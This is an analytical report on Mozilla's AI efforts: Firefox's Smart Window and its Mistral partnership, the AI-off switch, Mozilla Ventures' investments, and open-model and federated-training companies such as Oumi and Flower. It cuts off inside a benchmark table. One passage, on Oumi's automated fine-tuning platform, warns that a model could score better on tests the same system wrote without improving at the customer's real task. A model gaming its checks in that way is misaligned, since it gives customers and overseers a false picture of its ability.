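Smart Window is Mozilla's main attempt to build an AI assistant into Firefox. It grew out of the "AI Window" that Mozilla introduced in November 2025, and it was still in public beta in autumn 2026. People can open a new Smart Window or switch an existing Firefox window to it.

The assistant can use a person's open tabs and browsing history if they allow it. It can summarise pages, compare products across tabs and find a page someone visited months ago but can't remember the name of. Dotson (2026), in *Firefox updates Smart Window, a new in-browser AI assistant*, gives the example of someone choosing a new computer with a mess of shops and review sites open. A separate chatbot couldn't use those tabs unless the person copied in their contents. For answers that need current information, Mozilla uses Exa, an AI search company, and the assistant displays the sources.

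If Smart Window becomes popular, it could reduce Mozilla's royalties from Google before it earns anything itself. Searches by people comparing computers or looking for a present produce valuable advertisements, but if those people ask Smart Window and get results from Exa, Google has no revenue to share with Mozilla. Mozilla also has to pay for the computing behind each answer, whereas an ordinary Google search costs it almost nothing. Mozilla could reasonably reply that people will take these questions to an assistant anyway, and that it would rather they stayed in Firefox.

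### The agreement with Mistral

Mozilla and Mistral announced their partnership on 16 September 2026. Mozilla added the Mistral Small 4 model to Smart Window for users in the United States and Canada, and opened the beta in France with French-language support. Users can still choose other models. Mistral expects the United Kingdom and Germany to follow before the end of 2026.

Mozilla says it chose the model after testing it in Smart Window, including in several languages. Mozilla and Mistral want to tune it for regional languages, dialects and cultures instead of adapting an assistant designed for English speakers. This fits Mozilla's argument that the market serves some languages badly, although the large AI companies don't neglect French. A better test would be whether the partners do the same for languages with few speakers and little funding.

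The two companies describe the arrangement slightly differently. Mistral wrote that Smart Window "is now powered by Mistral models", which sounds as if it had replaced the other providers. Mozilla described Mistral Small 4 as one new option among many. Mozilla also called the shared idea an "open-source" alternative, while Mistral used the more precise term "open weight" for the models it has released since it began.

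Smart Window runs in the browser, but the Mistral model probably runs on outside servers. Neither company says so directly, though Mistral says that partners like itself agree to "zero data retention", which would be unnecessary if people's questions never left their computers. By default, Mozilla does not save the conversations on its own servers. These protections are useful but depend on the companies keeping their word. Someone with suitable hardware could avoid relying on the companies by running one of Mistral's open-weight models at home.

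The companies did not publish any financial terms. It is unclear whether Mistral pays for its place in Firefox, whether Mozilla pays for the computing, or how long the agreement lasts. They also did not say whether Mistral is the preselected model. Mozilla wrote only that it can "integrate and recommend Mistral without removing user choice". Preselection matters because most people keep the default. The $26 billion that Google paid each year for default positions gives some idea of what they can be worth.

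If Mistral pays Mozilla, the agreement could be an early example of the income Mozilla needs to replace search royalties, but if Mozilla pays, it is another cost, though perhaps a worthwhile one. In any case, a company of Mistral's size would struggle to match the $486 million a year that Google pays, especially for a feature still in testing.

Mistral mostly sells to businesses and has no widely used browser or phone operating system, so Firefox gives it a way to reach ordinary people. The deal is probably the best example so far of what Mozilla can offer an allied company without buying its shares. But the audience is limited to people in a few countries who choose to try a beta, and neither company said in its announcement how many there are.

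Firefox also gives users access to chatbots from the companies that Mozilla wants to counter. Its desktop sidebar lets people keep a chatbot open next to the page they are reading, and Mozilla's *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox* lists four choices: Anthropic's Claude, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat. The first three are from the large American companies. Mozilla's promise of a free choice limits how much it can use Firefox to favour its allies. It can hardly remove those three chatbots, and many users would object if it did.

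### The switch that turns AI off

Anthony Enzor-DeMeo angered many users on his first day as head of Mozilla Corporation. He had told interviewers that he planned to bring AI into Firefox, though he had also said the features would be optional. He responded by speeding up work on AI Controls, a section of Firefox's settings with a switch that blocks every current and future AI feature, along with the messages that promote them. People can also turn individual features on or off, such as translation or suggested names for tab groups.

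In the months after the launch, about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off specific features (Enzor-DeMeo, 2026, *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*). Users were more likely to reject features that felt like generative AI than features like translation, which many do not think of as AI.

The 1% may understate how many users object to AI, and Enzor-DeMeo warns against reading it as a sign that people love AI. Most people never change their settings. Someone who dislikes chatbots can ignore the sidebar and Smart Window, since both stay off until a person turns them on. People who had already left Firefox over AI would not appear in the figure, and those who use the switch may be more likely to stop Firefox from sending usage data to Mozilla.

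If the 1% figure applies to all of Firefox's roughly 200 million monthly users, about two million people have turned AI off. The switch probably reduces AI use very little, because few of them would have used the features anyway, and it gives them a reason to stay with Firefox, which still earns Mozilla money each time they search for something to buy.

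## Mozilla Ventures: how the fund chooses and finances companies

Mozilla can offer an ally like Mistral an audience through Firefox, and it invests in younger companies through Mozilla Ventures. Venture funds expect many of their companies to fail and hope that a few will grow enough to cover the losses. Mozilla's fund also wants companies whose work fits the Mozilla Manifesto, so it has fewer to choose from than an ordinary fund. It may, however, appeal to founders who are wary of conventional investors.

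Mozilla (2022) announced the fund on 2 November 2022 with an initial $35 million and three investments. Block Party made an app against harassment on social media, heylogin made a password manager for businesses, and Secure AI Labs helped medical researchers use patient data safely. ChatGPT came out four weeks later, and most of the investments the fund has publicised since then have been in AI.

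### Who runs the fund

Mohamed Nanabhay, the managing partner, leads the investment decisions, according to *Mozilla Ventures*, an entry in Altss' investor database. He came from the Media Development Investment Fund, which invests in independent news organisations and, like Mozilla Ventures, has to weigh a mission against returns. Before that he ran online news at Al Jazeera English, and he once sat on the Mozilla Foundation's board. Adam Mullinax, the other partner, has a 14-year background in private equity and venture capital, most recently at a $50 million early-stage fund.

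Mozilla's leadership page lists three members of the fund's board: Surman; Amy Keating, Mozilla's chief operating officer; and Bob Lisbonne, a former venture capitalist who launched the Mozilla project while at Netscape. All three have long ties to Mozilla. That is normal for a fund that invests its parent's money, but it means that nobody on the board represents an outside investor.

Altss lists the company that manages the fund as a public-benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as profit. It is registered with a state as an investment adviser, which fits a small fund, since advisers managing more than about $100 million usually register with the federal regulator instead.

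### How it picks companies

The fund finds some companies through Mozilla's network. The founder of Pindo, which makes voice software for East Africa, is a former Mozilla fellow who worked on Common Voice. The fund's staff learned about Galtea, which tests AI agents, while visiting the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, according to Mozilla Ventures' *Investing in founders that push the internet*. The fund has also worked with Betaworks, a New York investor that runs accelerators (short programmes that coach and finance new companies).

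Mozilla Ventures typically invests at the seed or pre-seed stage; at pre-seed, a company may have little more than a prototype. It can invest in any country, and in companies that sell to businesses or consumers. It occasionally backs older companies, or ones outside its usual themes, if they fit the mission especially well.

When Mozilla planned the fund, it said it would look first for founders with a compelling product vision and values that match its own, and only then consider the team, the product and the business. Mozilla wrote in its 2026–2028 strategy that the Manifesto had been a formal part of decisions throughout "Fund I". It did not explain whether there is a minimum standard, or whether a very good business can make up for a weak fit.

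At launch, Mozilla asked only that a product advance "one or more" values in the Manifesto, such as privacy, inclusion, transparency or human dignity. As written, this test is easy to pass, since almost any security company could claim to advance privacy. The fund's explanations of particular investments show more clearly what it looks for.

*Everything Intelligent Adapts* explains why Mozilla Ventures backed Adaption, a company that aims to make AI models cheaper to adapt to local needs. As part of its case, the fund argued that making models ever larger brings diminishing returns, and that methods using far less computing can deliver gains of 5 to 20 times. If that is right, a small company has a better chance against the big laboratories.

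The rest of the fund's case for Adaption was about its founders. Sara Hooker grew up in several African countries and led Aya, a project in which 3,000 researchers built AI for 101 languages. Sudip Roy spent seven years working on Google's machine-learning systems. The fund wrote that it does not invest for "generic 'technical credibility'" and wants founders "whose work and worldview align with ours". It praised Adaption's belief in open technology but did not mention any plan by the company to publish its models or code. The fund evidently judges a company's general direction and does not require open source, a looser standard than you would expect from the talk of an open-source alliance.

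### What $35 million buys

Mozilla Ventures had invested in more than 55 companies by January 2026. Dividing its $35 million among 55 companies gives at most about $640,000 each, and the average first investment is probably much smaller. Venture funds commonly spend about 2% of their money each year on salaries and other costs, which over ten years would take $7 million and leave $28 million. Many funds also hold back a third or more of the remainder to invest again in companies that do well. If Mozilla Ventures held back a third, it would have about $340,000 for each first investment.

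The group's accounts also suggest that the investments are small. The value of Mozilla's stakes in young companies rose by only $8 million between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, to $23.9 million. Over roughly the same period, the fund went from three announced investments to more than 45, so the value rose by about $190,000 for each new company. Mozilla probably paid more than that per company, since failed companies lower the total, but an average near $640,000 looks unlikely.

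Pipeseed, another investor database, lists the fund's usual first investment as $250,000 to $2 million without giving a source. The lower end is believable, since $35 million would have paid for only 17 companies at $2 million each.

The share of a company this buys depends on the company's valuation, which start-ups rarely publish. Seed investors together often receive around 20% of a company, so a $4 million round would usually value it at about $20 million, including the new money. The table applies that 20% share to four seed rounds the fund joined. The amounts come from the fund's posts, except for Probabl's, which comes from Pipeseed.

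| Seed round | Size of round | Share bought with $640,000 | Share bought with $340,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jozu, 2025 | $4 million | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| Musubi, 2025 | $5 million | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Probabl, 2024 | $6.1 million | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Era, 2026 | $9 million | 1.4% | 0.8% |

Mozilla probably starts with 1% to 3% of a typical company. Its share shrinks each time the company issues new shares, unless Mozilla buys some of them. Several later funding rounds could easily halve it.

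Mozilla could have bought larger stakes in fewer companies. One reason to spread the money is that Mozilla also wants the fund to serve as a "radar" for trends, talent and partners, and 55 small stakes are better for that than 15 large ones. The drawback is that Mozilla has little power over any of the companies.

### Side letters and the influence of a small shareholder

An owner of 2% cannot choose a director, stop a sale or prevent a change of strategy. The lead investor normally has the most power in a funding round. It negotiates the price and main terms and often takes a board seat, while the other investors mostly accept what it has agreed. Fundable's *Mozilla Ventures*, a database entry that covers 22 of the fund's investments, lists the fund as lead investor in only two.

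This makes the side letters more important, because Mozilla can agree on one with a founder without changing the deal for everyone else. In its strategy, Mozilla called them "lightweight" but did not give their terms. Start-up investors generally use side letters to get regular financial information or the right to buy shares in later rounds. Investors with a social mission sometimes also ask the company to promise, for example, to report on its product's social effects or to avoid certain customers. The word "lightweight" suggests that Mozilla asks for terms like these rather than a veto.

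Such promises would be hard to enforce. If a founder promised to keep a product open source and later closed it, Mozilla could sue for breach of contract. But it would struggle to show that it had lost money, and its shares might even have risen in value. Suing would also hurt Mozilla's reputation with other founders. The letters are probably most useful at the start, when they make both sides discuss what the company will and won't do. They are likely to be least useful if a large technology company buys the start-up, when the mission would be most at risk.

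### The AI companies in the portfolio

At least 27 of the fund's companies work on AI. This counts every company that Mozilla, the fund or an investor database has named as a holding, if Mozilla or the database describes its product as AI or a tool for AI. Three of the 27 (Adaption, Era and Galtea) first appeared in the fund's announcements in 2026. The other 24 make up about 44% of the 55 companies Mozilla had backed by January 2026. The true share is probably higher, because the fund has publicised some holdings much more than others.

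That is consistent with Miciano's reference to "dozens of AI startups" in *Mozilla bets on an open-source counterweight in the global AI race*. Mozilla used a narrower category in its strategy, counting more than ten *open-source* AI companies in the portfolio in June 2025.

Most of the company names come from the fund's posts and from *Backing bold ideas*, an essay Nanabhay wrote about two years after the launch. *Mozilla Ventures Startups*, a Mozilla Festival list of exhibitors at Mozilla's 2025 conference, adds Plastic Labs and Transformer Lab. Details of funding rounds come from the fund and from databases, including Massinvestor's *VC Mozilla Ventures* for Union.ai and Teaserclub for Credo AI and Plastic Labs. A dash marks a detail without a confirmed source, and "by" before a date means the fund invested no later than that date.

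| Company | Year and round | Size of round | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Building, training and running models** | | | |
| Adaption | Announced 2026 | — | — |
| Union.ai | Backed 2025; Series A 2026 | $38.1 million | — |
| Jozu | Seed, 2025 | $4 million | — |
| Oumi | 2025 | — | — |
| Transformer Lab | By November 2025 | — | — |
| Hugging Face | By June 2025 | — | — |
| Probabl | Seed, 2024 | $6.1 million | — |
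| Answer.AI, Flower AI, Lelapa AI, Nous Research | By late 2024 | — | — |
| **Testing, governing and verifying AI** | | | |
| Galtea | Announced 2026 | — | — |
| Fiddler AI | Backed by late 2024; Series C 2026 | $30 million | RPS Ventures |
| Credo AI | Series B, 2024 | — | — |
| Trail | Pre-seed, 2024 | — | — |
| Armilla AI, Holistic AI, Themis AI, Truepic, Vera | By late 2024 | — | — |
| **Using AI in products, or handling data for it** | | | |
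| Era | Seed, 2026 | $9 million | Abstract Ventures and BoxGroup |
| Musubi | Seed, 2025 | $5 million | — |
| Plastic Labs | Pre-seed, 2025 | — | — |
| Koodos, Roseman | 2025 | — | — |
| Pindo | By late 2024 | — | — |
| Secure AI Labs | 2022 | — | — |

Series A, B and C are the rounds that usually follow seed, each typically larger than the one before.

The total depends on how broadly one defines an AI company. The table includes Koodos and Roseman because Mozilla listed them among its investments in "open and trustworthy AI". The total would be 20 if it included only the first two groups, whose products are for making or checking AI.

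Hugging Face is unlike the fund's other holdings. It runs the main website for sharing open models and was already well known before Mozilla Ventures existed, so it is hardly a seed-stage company. Mozilla named it in the strategy as an example of the fund's holdings, but Nanabhay left it out of his essay, which names 14 of the other AI companies in the table. The fund may have bought a few shares later under its exception for older companies. Mozilla can claim very little credit for Hugging Face's success, and it would be misleading to judge the portfolio by its most famous company.

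### The record so far

Some companies in the portfolio have raised much larger sums. Fiddler raised $30 million in January 2026, and Mozilla Ventures was one of seven existing investors that put in more money, according to Mozilla Ventures' *Fiddler Raises $30M Series C to Power the Control Plane* (2026). Union.ai raised $38.1 million in February. These rounds show that other investors think the companies are worth backing, but they do not give Mozilla any cash.

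Mozilla has not reported a profitable exit, either in its strategy or in its annual report. An exit is the sale or stock-market listing of a company, which lets the fund turn its shares into cash. The fund is four years old, which is early for an exit, so the lack of a reported one is weak evidence against it.

Mozilla also has not published a list of closures or write-downs. Some companies in a seed portfolio of this size have very likely failed, but start-ups tend to close quietly while their investors publicise the successes. At least one of the first three companies, Block Party, has had to change course. In 2022 it filtered harassment on social media, but by November 2024 the Washington Post was recommending it as a way to fix privacy settings.

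Mozilla allows each fund 10 to 12 years to replenish the reserves. For a fund launched in late 2022, the deadline falls between late 2032 and late 2034. Mozilla's current strategy ends in 2028, so its leaders will have to decide whether to put more money into start-ups well before they know how the first $35 million performed.

Mozilla's small stakes make its financial goal hard to meet. If it owns an average of 1% of its companies when they are sold, they must sell for a total of $3.5 billion for Mozilla to recover its $35 million. If Mozilla had instead put that money into government securities at 4% a year, it would have about $54 million after 11 years. To match that, the companies would have to sell for $5.4 billion. One very successful company can be worth that much, but most seed funds never own a stake in one.

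### The search for more money

Mozilla has looked for partners since its 2022 announcement, when it invited interested investors to get in touch. In January 2026, Storyboard18 reported that the fund was seeking additional capital. Mozilla does not appear to have announced a second fund or an outside investor since then, although its use of "Fund I" in the strategy implies that it is considering a second fund.

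The fund kept investing in 2026, so it either still had some of the first $35 million or had received more from Mozilla. It probably had some left, because 55 first investments at $340,000 each would cost under $19 million.

Mozilla could easily pay for a second fund of the same size alone, since $35 million is about 2.5% of its reserves. Outside money would let it invest more without increasing its own risk, and would show that other people trust its judgement. But outside investors would take a share of the profits and would probably want some influence over the fund's decisions. Ordinary pension funds or wealthy families might press it to choose companies for their returns alone. Charitable foundations would be a better match, although they have less money to invest and many prefer to make grants.

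### Whether the fund's money makes a difference

An investment in a good company may make no difference to it. If a start-up wants to raise $5 million and has offers of $8 million, Mozilla's $500,000 replaces another investor's money, and the company raises the same amount. For the "rebel alliance" to be more than a list of companies Mozilla likes, at least some of them must be better off because Mozilla invested.

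For the larger rounds this is doubtful. The six rounds of known size in the table add up to $92.2 million. If Mozilla put $640,000 into each, it supplied about 4% of the money. Fiddler's other investors included Lightspeed, Lux Capital and Insight Partners, which could easily have covered Mozilla's share. Era's seed round had two lead investors and at least one other participant besides Mozilla. Adaption's founders had led well-known projects at Google and the AI company Cohere, and people with such records rarely have trouble raising money in the current AI boom.

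Mozilla's money probably mattered more in small early rounds. According to Mozilla Ventures, Germ Network, which makes a private messaging app, named only K5 Global and Mozilla Ventures as investors when it announced its pre-seed funding in 2024. Musubi's announcement named three investors, including Mozilla. Losing one of so few investors could have delayed the company or left it with less money. Pindo in Rwanda and Lelapa AI, which builds language models in Africa, also had far fewer local investors than a company in California. Nanabhay's argument that the fund removes some of founders' biggest hurdles by "democratizing access to funding" is most convincing for companies like these.

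Founders tend to emphasise what kind of investor Mozilla is. Fifty of them, from 30 of the fund's companies, met in Barcelona in November 2025. Mozilla's *How founders are meeting the moment* summarises the meeting and includes the lesson that "misaligned capital can quietly erode your mission". Open-source companies may need several years to build a community before they earn much, and an impatient investor could push them to close their code sooner. Mozilla can wait, but a patient owner of 2% gives little protection if the other investors are impatient. The benefit therefore depends on Mozilla attracting similarly patient investors or leading more rounds itself.

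Mozilla also offers the fund's companies non-financial support. It gave them 15 sessions and 17 booths at its 2025 festival, where they could meet customers and each other. Anna Spitznagel, a co-founder of Trail, told an interviewer that Mozilla's support had opened opportunities to work on open-source frameworks, according to Miciano. Founders at the Barcelona meeting said that large businesses often choose the biggest supplier out of fear. Mozilla's reputation might make that fear a little easier for a small company to overcome.

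These accounts come from Mozilla and from founders it funded, so they are likely to be favourable. Even so, none of the founders claimed that their company would have failed without Mozilla. The fund has probably been decisive for a few very young companies and for some outside the main technology centres, and a minor help to most of the rest. Mozilla could make a stronger case that its investments matter by publishing which rounds it joined before a lead investor had committed, because other investors often follow an early commitment.

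## Companies that help others build open models

Several companies in Mozilla Ventures' portfolio make tools for people who build or adapt AI models. They are the part of the portfolio closest to Mozilla's idea of an alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic, although most don't offer a rival to ChatGPT or Claude.

How much such tools can reduce dependence on closed models depends on which kind of training they make easier. In pre-training, a developer builds a model from scratch by having it predict an enormous amount of text, which takes a lot of computing power. In fine-tuning, a developer trains a finished model a little more, on a much smaller set of examples, to make it better at a particular job. A business that fine-tunes an open-weight model may no longer need ChatGPT for that job, but it still needs companies such as Meta, Alibaba or Mistral to keep releasing models.

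### Oumi

Oumi is a public-benefit corporation based near Seattle. Manos Koukoumidis, who previously led AI projects at Google Cloud, and Oussama Elachqar, a former Apple engineer, launched it in January 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it raised $10 million in seed funding, led by the venture firms Venrock and Obvious. Mozilla Ventures invested in the same year.

Koukoumidis thinks a shortage of good tools is holding back open AI. "For open source to succeed, you must provide the tools everyone needs," he said at the launch. He compared the moment to the arrival of Linux, as Mozilla does in its strategy.

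Oumi's free platform covers the whole process of making a model, from preparing data to deploying the finished model. According to NeuronFeed's *AI's Linux moment*, it can train models with 10 million to 405 billion parameters. Researchers can publish their code, data and settings together, which lets others repeat the work and is much more open than releasing only the weights.

In March 2026 Oumi added a paid platform for businesses that lack the staff to build models themselves. SiliconANGLE's *Oumi aims to simplify and automate custom AI model development* (2026) describes roughly this process:

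1. The customer describes a task in ordinary language, such as sorting insurance claims by type.
2. The platform sets up tests to measure how well a model does the task.
3. It analyses the model's mistakes and generates artificial training examples to address them.
4. It fine-tunes the model on those examples, tests it again and repeats the cycle.

Oumi claims this can be up to 100 times faster than the usual process, cutting months of work to hours. That figure doesn't measure how good the resulting model is. Letting one system write the tests, produce the training data and mark the results is also risky, because a model could keep improving on the tests without getting better at the customer's real work. A careful customer would hold back some real examples for a final check.

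Customers pay for the computing they use, and Koukoumidis says the labour they save is worth much more than the bill. The free version had nearly 9,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by March 2026, though people also star software that interests them but that they don't use. Deep Tech Week's *Oumi.ai* lists researchers at Stanford, MIT and Oxford among Oumi's users.

Oumi probably reduces dependence on closed models for narrow, repetitive jobs, where a small specialised model can be cheaper and faster than a large general one. Koukoumidis says many businesses start with a large off-the-shelf model and then want to switch to a small specialised one. However, the paid platform starts from models that other companies have released. A customer could use the free platform to pre-train a new model, but would have to find the computing power elsewhere.

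### Transformer Lab

Transformer Lab, from Kitchener, Ontario, makes software for AI researchers. Mozilla first supported its founders, Ali Asaria and Tony Salomone, through Mozilla Builders, a programme for open-source AI projects that lists both men as contributors. Mozilla Ventures later bought shares in the company in an early funding round. The company announced a pre-seed round in February 2026, and BetaKit's *Ali Asaria's Transformer Lab launches worldwide* names Hawktail and Ripple Ventures among the investors.

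The software is meant to replace the old scripts and manual steps that many research groups rely on. A researcher can download a model from Hugging Face, add data, fine-tune the model and evaluate it from one screen. Transformer Lab's *The Open Source Platform for Training Advanced AI Models* lists Llama, Mistral, Gemma and dozens of other released models that work with the software.

The version for teams also connects these experiments to shared computers. Transformer Lab says the same experiment can run on a laptop or a large cluster, through programs such as Slurm and SkyPilot that queue jobs and assign them to machines. The software then automatically runs standard or custom tests on the model, so the team can compare experiments.

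Its customers include university groups and "neolabs", new companies that hope to compete with the large AI developers (Hemmadi, 2026, *Mozilla's open source AI alliance is taking on Big Tech*). Asaria told Hemmadi that researchers everywhere should be able to match the standard of work now found only at the largest AI companies. Better software can't achieve that by itself. It may help a university waste less time on the chips it has, but the university will still need more chips.

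Transformer Lab would do most to reduce dependence on closed models if its neolab customers used it to develop strong new models and then released them. Asaria also plans for the company to build its own models eventually. For now, it mainly helps people study and improve other developers' models.

### Founders and the "rebel" label

Spitznagel, a founder of Trail, which makes software for AI governance, is cautious about Mozilla's rebel label, according to Miciano. Spitznagel wants to join a revolution that "actually enables us to deploy AI and not hinder it".

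Miciano adds that the founders of Oumi and Transformer Lab expressed similar views, but doesn't quote either of them on the label. They may share Spitznagel's caution, or only her sense that an informal group of like-minded companies exists. Koukoumidis criticised large technology companies for "taking a lot of shortcuts" on safety, and said that small teams can't compete at scale unless they work together. Asaria sounds more confident, telling Hemmadi that "the community as a whole is able to compete", even if the leading models look unbeatable.

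### Flower and federated learning

Flower Labs makes open-source software for training a model on data that stays in many places. Daniel Beutel, Taner Topal and Nicholas Lane, a professor at Cambridge, founded the company in 2023, and it works from London and Hamburg. The venture firm Felicis led its $20 million funding round in February 2024, and Mozilla Ventures took part, according to Silicon Canals' *German startup Flower Labs secures €18.5M to train AI on distributed data*. Kahn (2024) reported a valuation of $100 million.

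Flower's main method is federated learning. Suppose three hospitals want to train a model together but are not allowed to share patient records. A central server sends each hospital the same starting model, and each trains its copy on its own records. The hospitals send back their updated parameters but not their records. The server averages the parameters, giving more weight to hospitals with more data, and sends out the result for another round.

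Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google published this procedure, called federated averaging, in 2017. The server calculates:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of sites, $\theta_k$ is the set of parameters from site $k$ after local training, $n_k$ is the number of training examples at site $k$, and $n$ is the total number of examples across all sites.

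The table works through one round for a single parameter that starts at 0.40.

| Hospital | Records | Value after local training | Weight | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| C | 6,000 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 1.0 | **0.53** |

The new shared value is 0.53. A simple average would have given 0.43, because hospital A would have counted as much as hospital C. The server repeats this calculation for every parameter in the model, which can mean billions of times per round.

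Because of the weighting by size, the shared model may work poorly for a small site like hospital A if its patients differ from everyone else's. The method also doesn't guarantee privacy, because an attacker can sometimes work out details of the training data from the updated parameters. Developers can reduce this risk by adding random noise to the updates, or by encrypting them so that the server can read only their total.

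Flower's users are mostly organisations with sensitive data. Y Combinator, a start-up programme that has backed the company, names Banking Circle, Nokia, Porsche and the browser company Brave. Tech.eu's *Cambridge University spinout launches AI model "competitive" with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) adds the NHS and JP Morgan.

Flower Labs (2025) announced in March that Mozilla's Thunderbird would use its software for Thunderbird Assist, a planned set of AI features. The software runs a model on the user's device and sends harder requests to a private cloud service if the user agrees. Progress seems to have been slow, since in January 2026 Mozilla still described Thunderbird Assist as something it would experiment with that year.

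### Training large language models over the internet

Federated learning could also help people without a large data centre to pre-train a model together. In ordinary training, the chips exchange information after every step, so they need very fast connections. With federated averaging, each site can take hundreds of steps between exchanges.

In March 2024, *Introducing FlowerLLM* (Lane, Sani and Iacob, 2024) announced a language model with 1.3 billion parameters that Flower and Cambridge had trained in this way. It described the model as more than three times the size of the previous record holder, from Google DeepMind. Later projects trained much larger models with the same basic approach of local training followed by averaging.

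| Model | Parameters | Time spent communicating | Quality against ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photon, 2024 | 7 billion | 0.1 of 95.6 hours | Perplexity of 13.8, against 16.6 (lower is better) |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 8.3 minutes after every 38 minutes of computing | Below LLaMA-2-7B on all seven tests |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of computing | Above LLaMA-2-70B on two of seven tests |

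Only Photon comes from Flower and its Cambridge partners. Sani, Iacob and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter model at four sites in Utah, Texas, Quebec and Maharashtra, India, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips. A server in England coordinated the training.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A score of 13.8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely options. The federated model scored better than one trained in the ordinary way with the same computing resources, which surprised the researchers. They credit the combination of small batches of data and unusually large adjustments at each training step.

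Their comparison of training times favours Photon because it assumes a fairly slow connection between the machines. Photon took 95.6 hours to reach a given perplexity. Ordinary training took 147.9 hours, of which 97.2 were spent communicating and only 50.7 computing. With the much faster links inside a data centre, ordinary training could have finished in little more than 50 hours, well ahead of Photon.

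Photon also needed nearly twice as much computing time to reach the same perplexity. That is hard to reconcile with its better score for equal resources, so the claim of higher quality deserves some caution. The researchers gave each site a random share of the same collection of web text, whereas real organisations would have more varied data. When Sani and colleagues tested a small model on different kinds of text at different sites, it still trained well if every site took part in every round, but less steadily when only some did.

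Covenant-72B is a better test of what the approach can do at scale. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) using ordinary internet connections. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants contributed over the run, with a maximum of 20 in any round. The developers compressed each update more than 146 times before sending it. They also scored the updates and rejected poor ones, which matters when strangers can take part.

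Covenant-72B scored close to comparable models trained in data centres. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and 65.5% for K2, an open model with 65 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, below LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3% and K2's 82.9%. The comparison is rough because Meta trained its model on almost twice as much text.

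However, LLaMA-2 came out in 2023. *ImportAI 449*, an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been "pleased to play with in 2023 or 2024".

The main obstacle to catching up is the amount of computing power these projects can gather. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest such projects had used about 1,000 times less computing than leading models such as Grok 4. Covenant-72B did little to narrow this gap. By the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, training it took about 4.8 × 10²³ calculations, within the range Epoch AI gave for earlier projects.

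Epoch AI also found that the computing power used by these projects had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, the projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely within the decade, because the organisers would have to attract an enormous number of chips. Adding sites also makes training less efficient. Going from one to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the computing power.

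Another limitation is that every participant must be able to hold the whole model. For Covenant-72B, that meant at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which cost about $50 an hour to rent in mid-2026, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*. Cruz works on a competing method that splits the model across many machines, so someone can join with a single chip for as little as $1.25 an hour. His team used it to start training a 100-billion-parameter model, but stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. The run showed that the system works, but producing a useful model would take far more training.

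At these prices, Mozilla could probably afford a run like Covenant-72B. With an average of about 17 participants per round, the run would have needed around 5,500 rounds of 21 minutes each, or about 80 days. At $50 an hour per participant, the computing would cost roughly $1.6 million, not counting staff, failed experiments or spare participants. Mozilla hasn't announced a stake in Covenant-72B, but two of the researchers work at Mila, the Montreal AI institute that became Mozilla's research partner in March 2026.

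### Fine-tuning with private data

Federated learning looks more immediately useful for adapting existing models. In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model to find medical terms in patient notes and identify how they were related. With up to five sites, the results were almost the same as training on all the data together. With ten sites, accuracy was 3.9 points lower for finding terms and 7.5 points lower for identifying relationships.

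Hospitals are often not allowed to pool their data, so the more important comparison for them may be with training alone. With ten sites, the federated model scored 21.8% higher for relationships on one set of hospital records than a model trained at a single site. The researchers created their sites by dividing the data randomly, so hospitals with different patients and ways of writing notes might see smaller gains.

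Results also depend on the starting model. *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared federated and ordinary fine-tuning of three models that control robots, with the training data divided among eight sites.

| Starting model | Tasks completed after ordinary fine-tuning | Tasks completed after federated fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
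| π0.5 | 97.00% | 97.50% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 96.75% | 91.00% |
| SmolVLA | 90.00% | 75.25% |

The first two models have about 3 billion parameters each, and their developers had already trained them on thousands of hours of data. The researchers think that such models need only small changes to learn new tasks, and that averaging preserves small changes better. SmolVLA is smaller and lost almost 15 points. If this holds more widely, hospitals and banks will get the most from Flower's method when somebody else has already released a strong model.

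### Flower's own models

In 2026, Flower began to offer its own language models as well as tools. Lizzy, which came out around May, has 7 billion parameters and specialises in knowledge of the United Kingdom. Anyone can download its weights, according to Flower Labs' *Flower Models*.

Endeavor, a much more capable general model, followed in September. Flower Labs (2026) says it combined the strengths of "leading open-weight models" with further training and what it had learned from Lizzy, but does not name the models it started from. A company that had raised a little over £23 million could hardly have pre-trained a model of this quality from scratch. Flower also doesn't say it used federated training to build Endeavor, so the model's scores are not evidence for that method.

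The scores themselves are high. The table compares the newer version with three competitors, using figures from Flower Labs' *Endeavor 1.1*.

| Test | Endeavor 1.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (advanced science) | 94.4 | 94.1 | 92.6 | 93.5 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 99.9 | 95.1 | 97.0 | 96.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 94.5 | 95.9 | 91.7 | 92.8 |
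| AIME 2026 (mathematics contest) | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 96.7 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 81.1 | 83.0 | 81.2 | 81.6 |

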